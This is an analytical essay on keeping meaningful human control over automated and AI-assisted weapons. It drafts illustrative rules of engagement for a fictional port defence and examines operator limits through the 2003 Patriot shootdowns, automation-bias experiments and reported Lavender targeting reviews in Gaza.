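Many air-defence systems have long let crews choose between manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes. The details differ, but in manual mode people generally identify the target and fire. In semi-automatic mode, the software tracks targets and computes how to hit them, and a person gives the order to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires unless someone stops it. The American Patriot missile system had separate settings for identification, which could be automatic or manual, and engagement, which could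 be automatic or semi-automatic. A crew could therefore let software identify aircraft while keeping the decision to fire.

Commanders also issue weapons control orders:

- "Weapons hold" means that crews may fire only in self-defence or in response to a formal order.
- "Weapons tight" means that they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile.
- "Weapons free" means that they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.

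These orders set the evidence that crews need before firing, while the modes determine whether a person or a machine fires, so "hold" does not mean manual and "free" does not mean automatic. A gunner under "weapons free" may fire by hand at an aircraft that nobody has identified. An automatic system under "weapons tight" may fire without human approval, but only at objects that meet the criteria for a hostile target. An airliner with a broken transponder could be in more danger from the gunner. Closer human control does not make up for a low standard of identification, so a drafter has to set both the order and the mode.

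Commanders can vary the orders by area and type of target. They might order "weapons free" for ballistic missiles, which have no crew and are hard to mistake for airliners, and "weapons tight" for aircraft. That resembles the distinction between objects and crewed targets in Amoroso and Tamburrini's exceptions. American forces also issue air-defence warnings, in which white means that an attack is unlikely, yellow probable, and red imminent or under way. A rule could permit automatic mode only under a red warning, a condition crews already know how to recognise.

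Self-defence complicates even this well-rehearsed system. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, the right of self-defence may or may not extend to defending others. Special instructions normally specify whether it does. A battery under "weapons hold" could therefore be allowed to defend itself but not the town behind it, unless those instructions covered the town.

Air defence is good evidence that forces can change the required control quickly, using a few words that everyone has practised. Mistakes still happen, and the ICRC notes that supervised systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could intervene. The method would also be hard to reproduce on land. "Weapons tight" depends on agreed ways of recognising a hostile aircraft, such as its course, speed and response to an electronic identification signal, and there are no equally convenient ways of recognising a hostile truck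 on a village road.

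## Writing control requirements into rules, with a worked example

After deciding how closely people should control a system in each situation, drafters have to write instructions an operator can follow under pressure. Vestner's 2024 essay for the Lieber Institute has the fullest list of what such instructions could cover. Most of the list had already appeared in Vestner's 2021 chapter, but there the limits on zones and tasks applied to the system, which would not act on information outside them. Engineers could program those rules into it. In the 2024 essay, the limits applied to operators, who could use the system only within them. A force probably needs both, because a programmed boundary works even if the operator forgets about it, and a person may notice that a cargo ship inside the boundary is full of refugees.

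### What each instruction is for

Limits on zones and tasks keep a system in the conditions it was tested in. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Badman et al., 2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the risks of AI-powered weapons. A list of tasks also guards against the gradual expansion of a system's role, as when a drone sent to look for smugglers ends up choosing targets because it happens to be overhead. These limits do not make a system fully predictable. An article in Just Security points out that no testing regime can predict every outcome, especially against an adversary that adapts.

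The rules also have to specify the mode of control, because the equipment often allows more than one. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a description of one system that can work with a human in, on or out of the loop, "depending on the preference of the operator". Without a rule, two crews with the same equipment may run it differently, and a tired crew may choose whichever mode needs the least work.

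Vestner does not define "time checks". The most useful way to read the term is as a deadline by which somebody must confirm that the conditions for using the system still hold. If nobody does, the system stops. This guards against decisions based on outdated information about the area. The interval between checks should be shorter than the time in which that information could become dangerously wrong. Drafters can sometimes calculate that time.

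Pre-set instructions can permit or forbid attacks on particular targets. A prohibition, such as an order never to engage the hospital ship at berth four, protects something planners already know about from a mistake by the software or the crew. A permission, such as one to attack a certain radar, spares the operator a hurried decision about a target that planners have had days to study. Permissions need an expiry date much more than prohibitions do, because acting on an outdated permission may kill people who have since moved in nearby, while following an outdated prohibition usually means missing a target.

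Vestner also suggests requiring a system to flag unexpected events. Alerts help a supervisor who is looking elsewhere, but a system can only flag what it can detect. If software classifies a ferry as a landing craft with high confidence, it will not send an alert. Drafters should require alerts for conditions the system can measure, such as a weak signal, a lost position fix or an object that matches nothing in its library.

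Operators, in turn, have to report certain events to their superiors, because otherwise what one crew learns may not reach anyone else. If three crews each see the software misidentify one boat, none of them has much reason for concern, but a commander who hears from all three might realise that the enemy has found a decoy that works.

Reserving a decision for a higher commander keeps a junior operator from improvising in a situation that nobody has tested or authorised the system for. Referral takes time, so the rule must also state what the crew does while it waits. Usually the crew should hold fire and keep watching.

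The last two instructions concern legal advice. According to the Lieber Institute essay, ROE can define when commanders must seek it. This is useful because a legal decision can look like a technical one. Changing a target profile from "missile boats" to "armed boats" may take a few keystrokes, but the new profile could include fishermen, who in some waters carry rifles to protect themselves from pirates. It is practical to require legal advice before anyone changes the profile, but not before every shot at an incoming drone.

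ROE can also specify whether an algorithm needs a new legal review if it develops new features with potential legal implications. Without such a rule, a permission could stay in force after the software has changed from the version that reviewers examined. Operators can't judge legal implications, so the trigger should be something they can see. For example, any change in the targeting software's version number could suspend the permission until a legal adviser confirms that the existing review still covers the software. This would not work for software that learns during use, because it can change without getting a new version number. Vestner considers the flexibility of ROE an advantage for such systems, but commanders change ROE by message, and the software could change many times between messages. Switching off learning during operations would be safer.

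### A fictional port

The following operation is invented, and its rules are illustrations that no armed force has issued. A coalition is protecting the main port of a country called Delta, at Delta's invitation, against its neighbour Echo. It has three systems:

- Unarmed surveillance drones patrol the coast and sort what they see into boats, vehicles and people.
- A gun on the breakwater shoots down incoming drones. In manual mode, the operator picks each target and fires. In automatic mode, the gun fires at approaching drones unless the operator stops it.
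- A loitering munition can attack a target that its operator has picked on live video. It can also search by itself for the radar signature of Echo's missile boats.

Phase 1 is deterrence, before any fighting starts. Phase 2 is open hostilities, and Phase 3 is stabilisation after a ceasefire. The "Sea Box" in the table is a square of sea, ten kilometres on each side, that starts eight kilometres offshore.

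| Function | Phase 1: deterrence | Phase 2: hostilities | Phase 3: stabilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Supervisory | Supervisory | Supervisory |
| Identifying boats, vehicles and people | Direct | Supervisory for missile boats in the Sea Box, otherwise direct | Direct |
| Engaging incoming munitions | Direct, but supervisory in a mass attack | Supervisory | Direct, but supervisory in a mass attack |
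| Engaging boats or vehicles | Direct, in self-defence only | Supervisory for missile boats in the Sea Box, otherwise direct | Direct, in self-defence only |
| Engaging people | Prohibited | Direct | Prohibited |

For engagements, "supervisory" means the weapon fires unless the operator stops it. "Incoming munitions" are attack drones, which the gun identifies as part of engaging them. The last row covers people on foot, while the crew of a boat or vehicle fall under the row above. "Prohibited" applies only to the gun and the loitering munition, so the guards at the port may still use their rifles.

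Navigation stays under supervisory control throughout, because an operator can usually correct a wrong turn. In Phase 1, the drones would also need a boundary well short of Echo's waters, where a wrong turn could cause a crisis.

The cells for boats change because the legal basis for attacking them changes. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) says that once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, American forces may engage its members without seeing a hostile act or hostile intent, unless those members are surrendering, wounded or sick. In the handbook's words, the basis for engagement "shifts from conduct to status". A radar signature is good evidence of status because it can show that a vessel is an Echo missile boat, but it is poor evidence of intent. In Phases 1 and 3, somebody has to judge whether the boat is about to attack. That judgement may come early, since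 under the handbook "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate.

Supervisory control in the Sea Box is the most debatable choice in the table. The argument for it is that several missile boats might switch on their radars at once, for a minute or less, before launching missiles. If the coalition expected only one boat at a time, direct control would be enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme is stricter, requiring a person to approve each attack on a crewed vessel even when no civilians are nearby.

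For the gun, the choice depends on how many drones one operator can handle. Suppose that a drone flies at 50 metres a second, that the camera shows it clearly at two kilometres, and that the gun must hit it at least 500 metres away. The operator has 30 seconds. At ten seconds per target, one operator can deal with three drones that arrive together, but not four. In Phase 1 a lone drone may belong to a television crew, or to an Echo patrol that would treat its loss as an attack, so a person should decide whether to fire. In Phase 2, large attacks are likely enough to justify leaving the gun in automatic mode. In Phase 3, the risk of debris falling on houses is a reason to return to manual selection. (Echo could send four harmless drones to provoke the gun into firing, so the coalition should keep the threshold secret.)

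The rules ban engaging people in Phases 1 and 3 because a loitering munition can only explode, whereas a guard can shout, fire a warning shot or grab an intruder. In Phase 2, soldiers storming the port are lawful targets, but an operator has to choose them and keep watching because they may surrender at any moment.

Such a ban could also prevent the coalition from using the munition in self-defence. States disagree about limits on unit self-defence, so the coalition could assign the munition to a contingent whose national rules allow the ban, and record the difference in its matrix of national rules.

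### From a slogan to a rule

Suppose the coalition's first draft reads, "Operators shall maintain meaningful human control." In Phase 3, a truck drives towards the port fence while the munition circles overhead. The operator cannot tell from the rule whether the software may select the truck as a target, whether a quick approval is enough, or what to do if the video freezes.

The coalition's members may also disagree about what the rule means. *Command Responsibility* (2021), a paper that tries to define "meaningful human control", warns that the United States and others may take the term to require measures that carry out the commander's intent and maintain human judgement. States more hesitant about autonomous weapons may take it to require direct human control of every possible action. One contingent could therefore let software pick the truck within limits the commander set, while another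 insisted on steering the munition by hand, and both would believe they were following the rule.

An official national phrase would not solve the problem, and the coalition's members would not share one. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, contrasts the American standard of human judgement with "appropriate human oversight" in a British policy of November 2024 and with NATO's formula about judgement and care. *Command Responsibility* proposes defining the required control as whatever is necessary for responsible command. That test suits a commander reviewing a whole set of rules, but the operator watching the truck still would not know what to do.

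The *Operational Law Handbook* tells drafters not to use ROE to convey strategy or doctrine, and the sentence about meaningful human control does little else. It would fit better in the narrative guidance on policy aims that, according to Cole and colleagues, political leaders may issue alongside the rules. To repair the rule itself, the drafter has to say who must act, which function they control, what they must do, and what happens if they cannot do it. For the munition, the result might be:

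> The munition operator must use live video to identify and select each boat or vehicle. The operator must cancel the attack if the video fails or the identification becomes doubtful.

Drafters can also err in the other direction. A nervous one might write:

> Having due regard to distinction and proportionality, the operator shall check the arming switch, keep the munition above 300 metres until it crosses phase line Blue, and select all targets personally unless circumstances require otherwise.

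The handbook warns against almost every part of this rule. ROE should not restate the law of armed conflict. Checking the arming switch is a safety step and belongs in the unit's standing procedures. The phase line, a line on the map used to coordinate movement, belongs with the coordinating instructions in the operation order. The most serious problem is the phrase "unless circumstances require otherwise", which lets the operator abandon the only requirement that matters. The handbook recommends putting any necessary exception in a separate sentence.

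Numbered rules may be too short for everything an AI system needs, and details moved elsewhere still matter. Experts at the November 2024 workshop behind the Asser Institute's *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discussed whether traditional numbered ROE could carry instructions specific to AI, and tried drafting guidelines for a fictional case. They favoured flexible guidelines that would draw on several military instruments. At the port, a numbered rule could require the operator to identify each boat, and a directive could specify which camera angles and image quality are good enough.

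### The port's draft rules

The Sanremo Handbook leaves the numbers from 150 upwards free, and the drafts below use them for a new Series 150. The words in italics fill the blanks, and a drafter at another port would change those words.

> **150 A.** In *Phases 1 and 3*, the gun operator must select each target. The watch officer may order automatic mode while *four or more drones* are closing on the port.
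>
> **150 B.** In *Phase 2*, the gun may fire automatically at *drones approaching over the sea*. An operator must watch the gun and be able to stop it. If the operator does nothing, the gun fires.
>
> **150 C.** In *Phase 2*, the loitering munition may search for and attack *Echo missile boats* in *the Sea Box* for up to *30 minutes*. Every *five minutes*, the operator must confirm that no civilian craft is in the Sea Box or within *four kilometres* of it. Without that confirmation, the search must stop. AMPN: *Commander Port Defence* retains this rule.
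>
> **150 D.** Except under 150 C, the munition operator must identify and select each boat or vehicle on live video. The operator must cancel the attack if the video fails or the identification becomes doubtful. In *Phases 1 and 3*, the operator may attack only in self-defence.
>
> **150 E.** In *Phases 1 and 3*, nobody may use the gun or the munition against people. In *Phase 2*, the operator must select each person or group on live video. This rule also applies in self-defence.

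Most Sanremo rules state that a use of force "is permitted" without specifying who may use it. That is usually adequate for warning shots, but a rule about control has to name the person because its purpose is to assign that person a task.

These draft rules govern how the coalition uses its weapons but don't authorise an attack. In Phase 2 that authority would come from Series 20, on using force to accomplish the mission, and from rule 30 A, which permits attacks on declared hostile forces within a specified area. Because that authority is separate, if a ceasefire begins and higher command cancels 30 A, the coalition is no longer authorised to use the munition to hunt missile boats, even if nobody remembers to cancel 150 C.

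The five-minute interval between checks in 150 C is based on how long a boat takes to cross the four-kilometre belt around the Sea Box. At 20 knots, or about ten metres a second, the crossing takes between six and seven minutes. If the belt is empty at one check, a boat at that speed cannot reach the box before the next. A wider belt would allow less frequent checks, but the surveillance drones would have more sea to watch.

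Because 150 C is retained, it has no effect until Commander Port Defence activates it, perhaps for a single night. The commander could add the remaining instructions on Vestner's list in amplification lines (marked "AMPN"). One line might suspend 150 B and 150 C whenever the targeting software changes, until the legal adviser has checked the review. Another might require the commander to get legal advice before adding a type of boat to the target profile.

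The gun operator would receive a much shorter version. The *Operational Law Handbook* recommends cards with short, active sentences that each express one idea. It also recommends a single card for all phases if planners know the rules in advance. The entry for Phase 1 could read: "Pick each target yourself. Go to automatic only when the watch officer orders it." The entry for Phase 2 could read: "Use automatic. Watch the screen. Stop the gun if you see anything other than a drone." If the rules change, the handbook suggests printing the new card in a different colour or dating it, so nobody relies on an old one.

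### The link fails

The Asser Institute's workshop summary calls for both comprehensive risk assessments and clear instructions. An easy way to start is to invent an incident and work out what each rule would require people to do.

In Phase 2, the munition is searching the Sea Box under 150 C. At 14:00 the operator confirms that the area is clear. At 14:02 Echo jams the communications link. The next confirmation is not due until 14:05, so the draft lets the munition keep searching and attacking for three minutes when nobody can stop it. A fishing boat at 20 knots that entered the belt just after the 14:00 check could not reach the box by 14:05, but a speedboat at 40 knots could, because it needs only a little over three minutes to cross the belt.

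The table required supervisory control in the Sea Box, and the draft allows three minutes without any. The drafter therefore adds a rule:

> **150 F.** Before launch, the operator must set the munition to stop searching and fly to *the disposal point at sea* if it loses contact for more than *five seconds*.

The words "before launch" are essential because an order to stop searching cannot reach the munition once the link is lost. Somebody must enter it as a setting while the munition is still on the ground. The confirmation requirement in 150 C must also be entered before launch, or the search will not stop when a check is missed. This requires Vestner's earlier idea of programming the rules into the system. Vestner also cites a safeguard in the 2012 edition of the American directive, meant to keep weapons from selecting and engaging targets without prior human approval, especially if communications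 fail.

Rule 150 D requires the operator to cancel the attack if the video fails, but a lost link would also block the order to cancel. If the link fails eight seconds before the munition hits a truck the operator has selected near the port gate, the operator cannot stop the attack. The drafter could require another setting that makes the munition turn away automatically if it loses contact during an attack on land. If the munition cannot pull out of its final dive, the coalition must either accept a few seconds in which nobody can intervene or avoid using the munition near the gate.

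In the Sea Box, the coalition might reasonably choose the opposite and let a munition already diving at a missile boat continue, because the target is military by nature and the operator has recently checked the surrounding water. Rule 150 F already allows this because it stops only the search, but the drafter should state this explicitly so that the crew doesn't have to infer it.

The strict setting also has a military disadvantage. Once Echo learns that jamming sends the munitions away, it will jam them whenever its missile boats leave port. Commander Port Defence could then request a change that lets the munition keep searching for two minutes after the last confirmation, whether or not the link works. That would leave much less time for a speedboat to arrive, but nobody would supervise the search after a link failure. The superior who receives the request would have to decide whether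 protecting the port from missiles is worth that risk. The incident does not settle that question, but because of it the superior can weigh the risk of a specific number of minutes.

### Civilians enter the zone

Two days later, three fishing boats carrying families out of the port head into the belt around the Sea Box, where the coalition has announced an exclusion zone. The Sanremo Handbook's model notice for such zones warns that vessels entering without authorisation may face defensive measures, including deadly force when necessary.

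Even with such a notice in place, the port's rules do not permit an attack on a vessel just for being in the zone. Sanremo rule 57 D permits deadly force against specified units that enter a specified area without permission. It would be a serious mistake for a drafter to specify "all vessels" and let the munition enforce the rule, because the munition could then attack the families because of where they were. A civilian boat does not become a military objective by entering a zone. Cole and colleagues state that warning zones do not relieve commanders of their duty to comply with the law of armed conflict. They also note that failing to answer a warning may count as evidence of hostile intent, but a fishing boat may have no working radio.

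The incident shows a gap in 150 C all the same. A surveillance drone spots the boats at 15:11, one minute after the last check. The operator knows that civilians are approaching but has no explicit duty to do anything until 15:15. Two more sentences would close the gap:

> The surveillance system must alert the operator when any craft comes within *four kilometres* of the Sea Box. The operator must stop the search at once unless the craft is clearly military.

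Under the second sentence, an unidentified boat stops the search, which is the right way to resolve doubt. The operator would also report the boats to the watch officer, who may be able to guide them out by radio or send a patrol boat.

Now an Echo missile boat appears behind the fishing boats. The coalition can't attack it under 150 C, but 150 D still applies, so an operator could select it on live video. Somebody must first judge whether the attack would be proportionate, weighing the danger to the families against the considerable advantage of stopping a boat that is about to fire at the port. The arrival of civilians has changed the required control from supervisory to direct, but it hasn't ruled out every attack. The last step of the Sanremo targeting checklist permits the attack but requires the attacker to keep monitoring and to reassess if circumstances change, so the operator may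 have to cancel if a fishing boat drifts alongside the missile boat.

The rules should also say when the autonomous search may resume. Resuming as soon as the last fishing boat leaves the Sea Box is too early, since the boat could turn round and be back within a minute. The operator should wait until the whole belt is empty and then make a new confirmation. Because 150 C is a retained rule, Commander Port Defence could also require the operator to ask before resuming.

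The gun needs a different response. If a ferry enters the harbour during a drone attack, the best solution is to keep the gun in automatic mode but close the sector in which its shells could strike the ferry. If the crew switched off automatic mode because civilians were present, the drones might hit the ferry. If they left the sector open, the gun could fire at a low-flying drone and hit the ferry behind it. Rule 150 B does not provide for closing sectors, so the drafter has to add a sentence: "The watch officer must close any sector in which the gun could hit a civilian vessel."

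## Whether operators can exercise the control a rule demands

The port's draft rules depend on people being able to do what the rules require. Under Rule 150 B, an operator must notice a mistake by the gun and stop it in time, and under 150 C, an operator must check a stretch of sea every five minutes, perhaps late at night. Psychologists and accident investigators who have studied this kind of work have found that a person can sit at the controls with a working stop button and still have little influence on what the machine does.

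### What an operator needs to intervene

The ICRC's three conditions for effective supervision are continuous awareness of the situation, enough time, and a working means of intervening, such as a permanent communications link or a physical switch. All three must hold at once. For example, a gun operator who has thirty seconds and a stop button still can't protect a ferry they haven't noticed.

The ICRC warns of three problems that can arise even when a system meets these conditions. The first is automation bias, or too much trust in the machine. The second is lost awareness, because someone who has only been watching a machine may not know enough about its current state to take over. The third is what the ICRC calls the "moral buffer", in which operators treat the machine as a legitimate authority and shift moral responsibility for the decision to it. The moral buffer is hard to measure,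 since a person can make the right choice and still feel that the machine made it.

Taking over can also be dangerous. The ICRC cites the crash of Air France Flight 447 as an example of how switching from autopilot to manual control can be catastrophic if the pilot doesn't know what the aircraft is doing. At the port, an operator who switched the gun to manual during a mass attack might spare one misidentified aircraft but let several drones through. Operators therefore need to practise deciding when to leave the machine alone as well as when to stop it.

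### How many seconds an operator has

An operator can stop an attack only if the warning before it is longer than everything that has to happen first:

> warning time > link delay + noticing + judging + acting

Suppose the port's loitering munition alerts its operator 12 seconds before it attacks. The picture and the order to stop take 2 seconds in total to travel over the link. The operator needs 3 seconds to notice the alert, 6 to judge whether the target is a missile boat, and 1 to press the button. That adds up to 12 seconds, which leaves no margin. If these figures are averages and the real times vary evenly around them, the operator will be too late about half the time.

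A drafter should therefore plan for slow responses. If the total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, a warning of about 17 seconds would be enough 95% of the time. (All these numbers are illustrative. A force would have to measure its own, preferably with tired crews.)

Engineers can shorten some of the steps with a faster link, a louder alarm or a better-placed button. But the operator exercises control only during the 6 seconds of judging, and those are the easiest to lose. If jamming lengthened the link delay from 2 seconds to 5, an operator who still had to meet the 12-second deadline would have only 3 seconds left to judge.

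Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, found that air defence operators often have only a couple of seconds to decide whether to authorise force. That is less time than the example allows for noticing the alert. In such cases the people who set the gun's sector, target profile and hours of operation have much more control over the outcome than the person watching the screen.

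### How many proposals an operator can check

An operator may have enough time to review one target but not all of them. Suppose eight systems each send one analyst 20 proposed targets an hour, and a proper review takes 30 seconds. The analyst would need 80 minutes to review the 160 targets proposed each hour.

An analyst who spends 30 seconds on each proposal leaves 40 unreviewed every hour. To review them all, the analyst would have to cut each review to 22.5 seconds. At 30 seconds each, proposals from six systems would fill the hour exactly, with no time to ask a colleague or look at a difficult picture twice, so four systems would be a more sensible limit. The limit matters most when the operator only has a veto, because unreviewed proposals then go ahead as attacks, whereas under an approval rule they wait.

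There are few public figures for real systems. The Conversation's *Gaza war* cites a Bloomberg report that an operator using Project Maven, an American system that recommends targets, could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. The software may assemble evidence that operators previously had to find themselves, so the faster rate isn't necessarily careless. But at 45 seconds each, 160 proposals would keep two people fully occupied for an hour.

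Too little work is also a problem. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked in 2004 how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and killed three aircrew. Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain the shootdowns, and John Hawley, an engineering psychologist there, worked on the answer. According to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), American Patriot units fired on 11 tracks in that campaign, of which nine were ballistic missiles and two were these aircraft.

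The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. Its transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that the crew didn't know about. As it descended, the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew sent an electronic request for identification, got no response, and fired in self-defence. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes:

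- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
- The battery had not loaded one of the identification codes that all coalition aircraft were using.
- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

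The crew had about a minute to decide, five times as long as in the 12-second example, and could have prevented the attack by doing nothing, but they lacked awareness. The British inquiry thought that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and ROE, and found no negligence. The British inquiry concluded that the ROE were "not robust enough". They permitted self-defence against anti-radiation missiles, but the crew relied mainly on the software to identify them. A drafter can reduce that dependence by requiring a second kind of evidence, as the Sanremo Handbook's rule 31 C does, if the crew has equipment that can supply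 it.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. In early April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for a target with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

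The pause gave people time to think, but the order that ended it also released the weapon, and the officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. Involving more people had not helped either. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the aircraft for a missile. The three crews were looking at the same faulty information, so they were not independent checks on one another.

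Hawley considers both accidents predictable and says he warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 working paper. Apparent success against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War had convinced the Army that it could trust the system, and it then cut training and put less experienced people in the crews. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but trainers did not tell operators, who mostly practised set drills. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, and that it may be unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex system reliably at all.

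Eleven engagements are too few to estimate an error rate. Hawley had argued against automatic mode for years before the accidents, but the British inquiry also blamed the training and the firing doctrine, so Hawley's explanation is hard to dismiss as a personal grievance. Two accidents are too few to establish the more pessimistic claim about supervision in general.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight. The case is almost the reverse of the moral buffer, since the Army put the responsibility on someone it had poorly prepared. A rule that makes an operator responsible without giving that person a realistic chance to intervene risks the same result.

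The US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then changed the rules so that crews could no longer fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. They shot down no more friendly aircraft, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission. The new rule in effect took Patriot out of the war, and luckily Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar mistakes still happen. In December 2024 an American warship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine.

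### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Accidents show that people can trust a machine too much, but not how often they do. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

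After AI advice, an estimated 20% of answers changed among people who knew least about AI and had used it least, 25% among those with somewhat more background, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The differences are modest, however, and the percentages measure reliance on AI rather than error, because changing an answer was sometimes right. Still, a short introductory course on AI might make operators trust it more than no course at all.

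The participants were also members of the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who had attended university and were no older than 25. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

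Across all rounds, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 (3.9%), and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as skill at the task, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Wrong advice therefore misled even the cadets about one time in twelve, on pictures they could have checked.

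The study suggests that military education helps, but cannot prove it. Only 45% of invited cadets took part, the two groups answered three years apart, and West Point may attract people who are already harder to sway. The cadets relied on the AI nearly twice as often when the researchers described it as extensively tested, although the "tested" AI was no more likely to be right. Relying more on a tested system is sensible if the description is accurate, but a system used in war may have passed its tests in very different conditions.

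Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would suggest a strong aversion to algorithms, but the figure is probably too high. It seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed the cadet's first answer, so there was nothing to change. The 516 rounds counted are about as many as all the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets with five rounds each, 44% of those rounds with AI advice).

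Distrusting a machine can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it. A rule that only required operators to doubt the machine could make such mistakes more likely.

A more serious gap for supervisory control is that the experiment measured only errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice. A supervisor with a veto usually fails by omission, letting an attack proceed because nothing on the screen seemed wrong. Participants also finished all ten rounds in a median of 12 minutes, so the experiment can't show what happens to someone's attention six hours into a night watch.

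Better software doesn't necessarily lead to better supervision. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A more accurate system can still be safer overall, even if its operator catches a smaller share of its errors. If a machine is wrong 10% of the time and its operator catches nine errors in ten, errors get through in 1% of cases. If a better machine is wrong 1% of the time and its operator catches only half the errors, they get through in 0.5% of cases. But the force would be wrong to describe the second operator as a strong safeguard.

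### Reported review times in Gaza

Analysts who review targets in an office may have a very long list to get through, even though they seldom face an incoming missile. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender, the Israeli system that supports targeting decisions in Gaza. In the extract published by Longreads (2024), a source says human staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" for the machine, and mentions spending about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. Fortune (2024) reports that the list reportedly contained as many as 37,000 people at one point, and that Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90% accurate. The sources were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts.

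The IDF (2024), Israel's military, rejects this account in a statement last updated in October 2026. It describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces may attack. Its procedures require a trained analyst to identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer to approve it, and a commander to decide whether to strike. The NZ Herald reports that the IDF told The Washington Post such tools had made the process more accurate.

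Both accounts could be partly true, because the IDF describes its procedures and the anonymous sources describe what they say people did. An analyst, an officer and a commander could all sign off on a target without any of them looking at it for long. Review times would help to settle the matter, but the IDF's statement gives none. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders accepted under their ROE. If they are right, the rules mattered more than how quickly people reviewed each target.

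The length of the list doesn't prove that the checks were hasty. At half an hour each, 37,000 reviews would take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts working ten hours a day could finish in less than three weeks. But Israel may not have had that many analysts for the job. According to The Conversation, an Israeli intelligence source told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), suggests that if the checks were as short as reported, the likely reasons were automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue.

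What a reviewer checks matters as much as how long the check takes. If "90% accurate" means that one in ten of the 37,000 people on the list was not a militant, then 3,700 people were listed by mistake. Checking that each target was male would remove any women among them, but none of the men. Spending longer on this check would not help. To identify the men listed by mistake, the reviewer would need evidence about what each person had done, preferably from a source that the software had not used.

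### Which remedies a rule can impose

Bode recommends stating clearly what the people involved are supposed to achieve, since diplomats have proposed roles as different as correcting the system's errors, acting as an emergency brake and remaining accountable. Someone who is there to correct misidentifications needs independent evidence and time to study it, someone acting as an emergency brake needs an alarm and a working stop button, and someone who will be accountable for an attack needs the authority to refuse it.

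Training has the most support, though much of that support comes from experience rather than experiments. Hawley recommends presenting crews with difficult cases so that they learn when to trust the system. In 2004 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, similarly called for Patriot training with "unbriefed surprises". The Army added scenarios based on the 2003 accidents and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened the training, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. When operational tests departed from the script, crews still made similar mistakes.

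The design of the interface determines what an operator can notice and stop. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, discusses displays that explain how software reached its output. These displays can reduce misplaced trust, but they also give the operator more to interpret. Kahn and colleagues cite research favouring designs that prompt people to verify the output independently. Their own experiment did this by having participants give an answer before they saw the AI's. An operator who sees the software's label first may never form a separate opinion, so automation bias in the field could be worse than the experiment suggests.

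Limits on workload follow directly from the arithmetic, and a commander can check whether crews are keeping to them. Their main drawback is that the force needs more operators or has to attack fewer targets. They do nothing to reduce boredom, and shorter watches are a better remedy for that.

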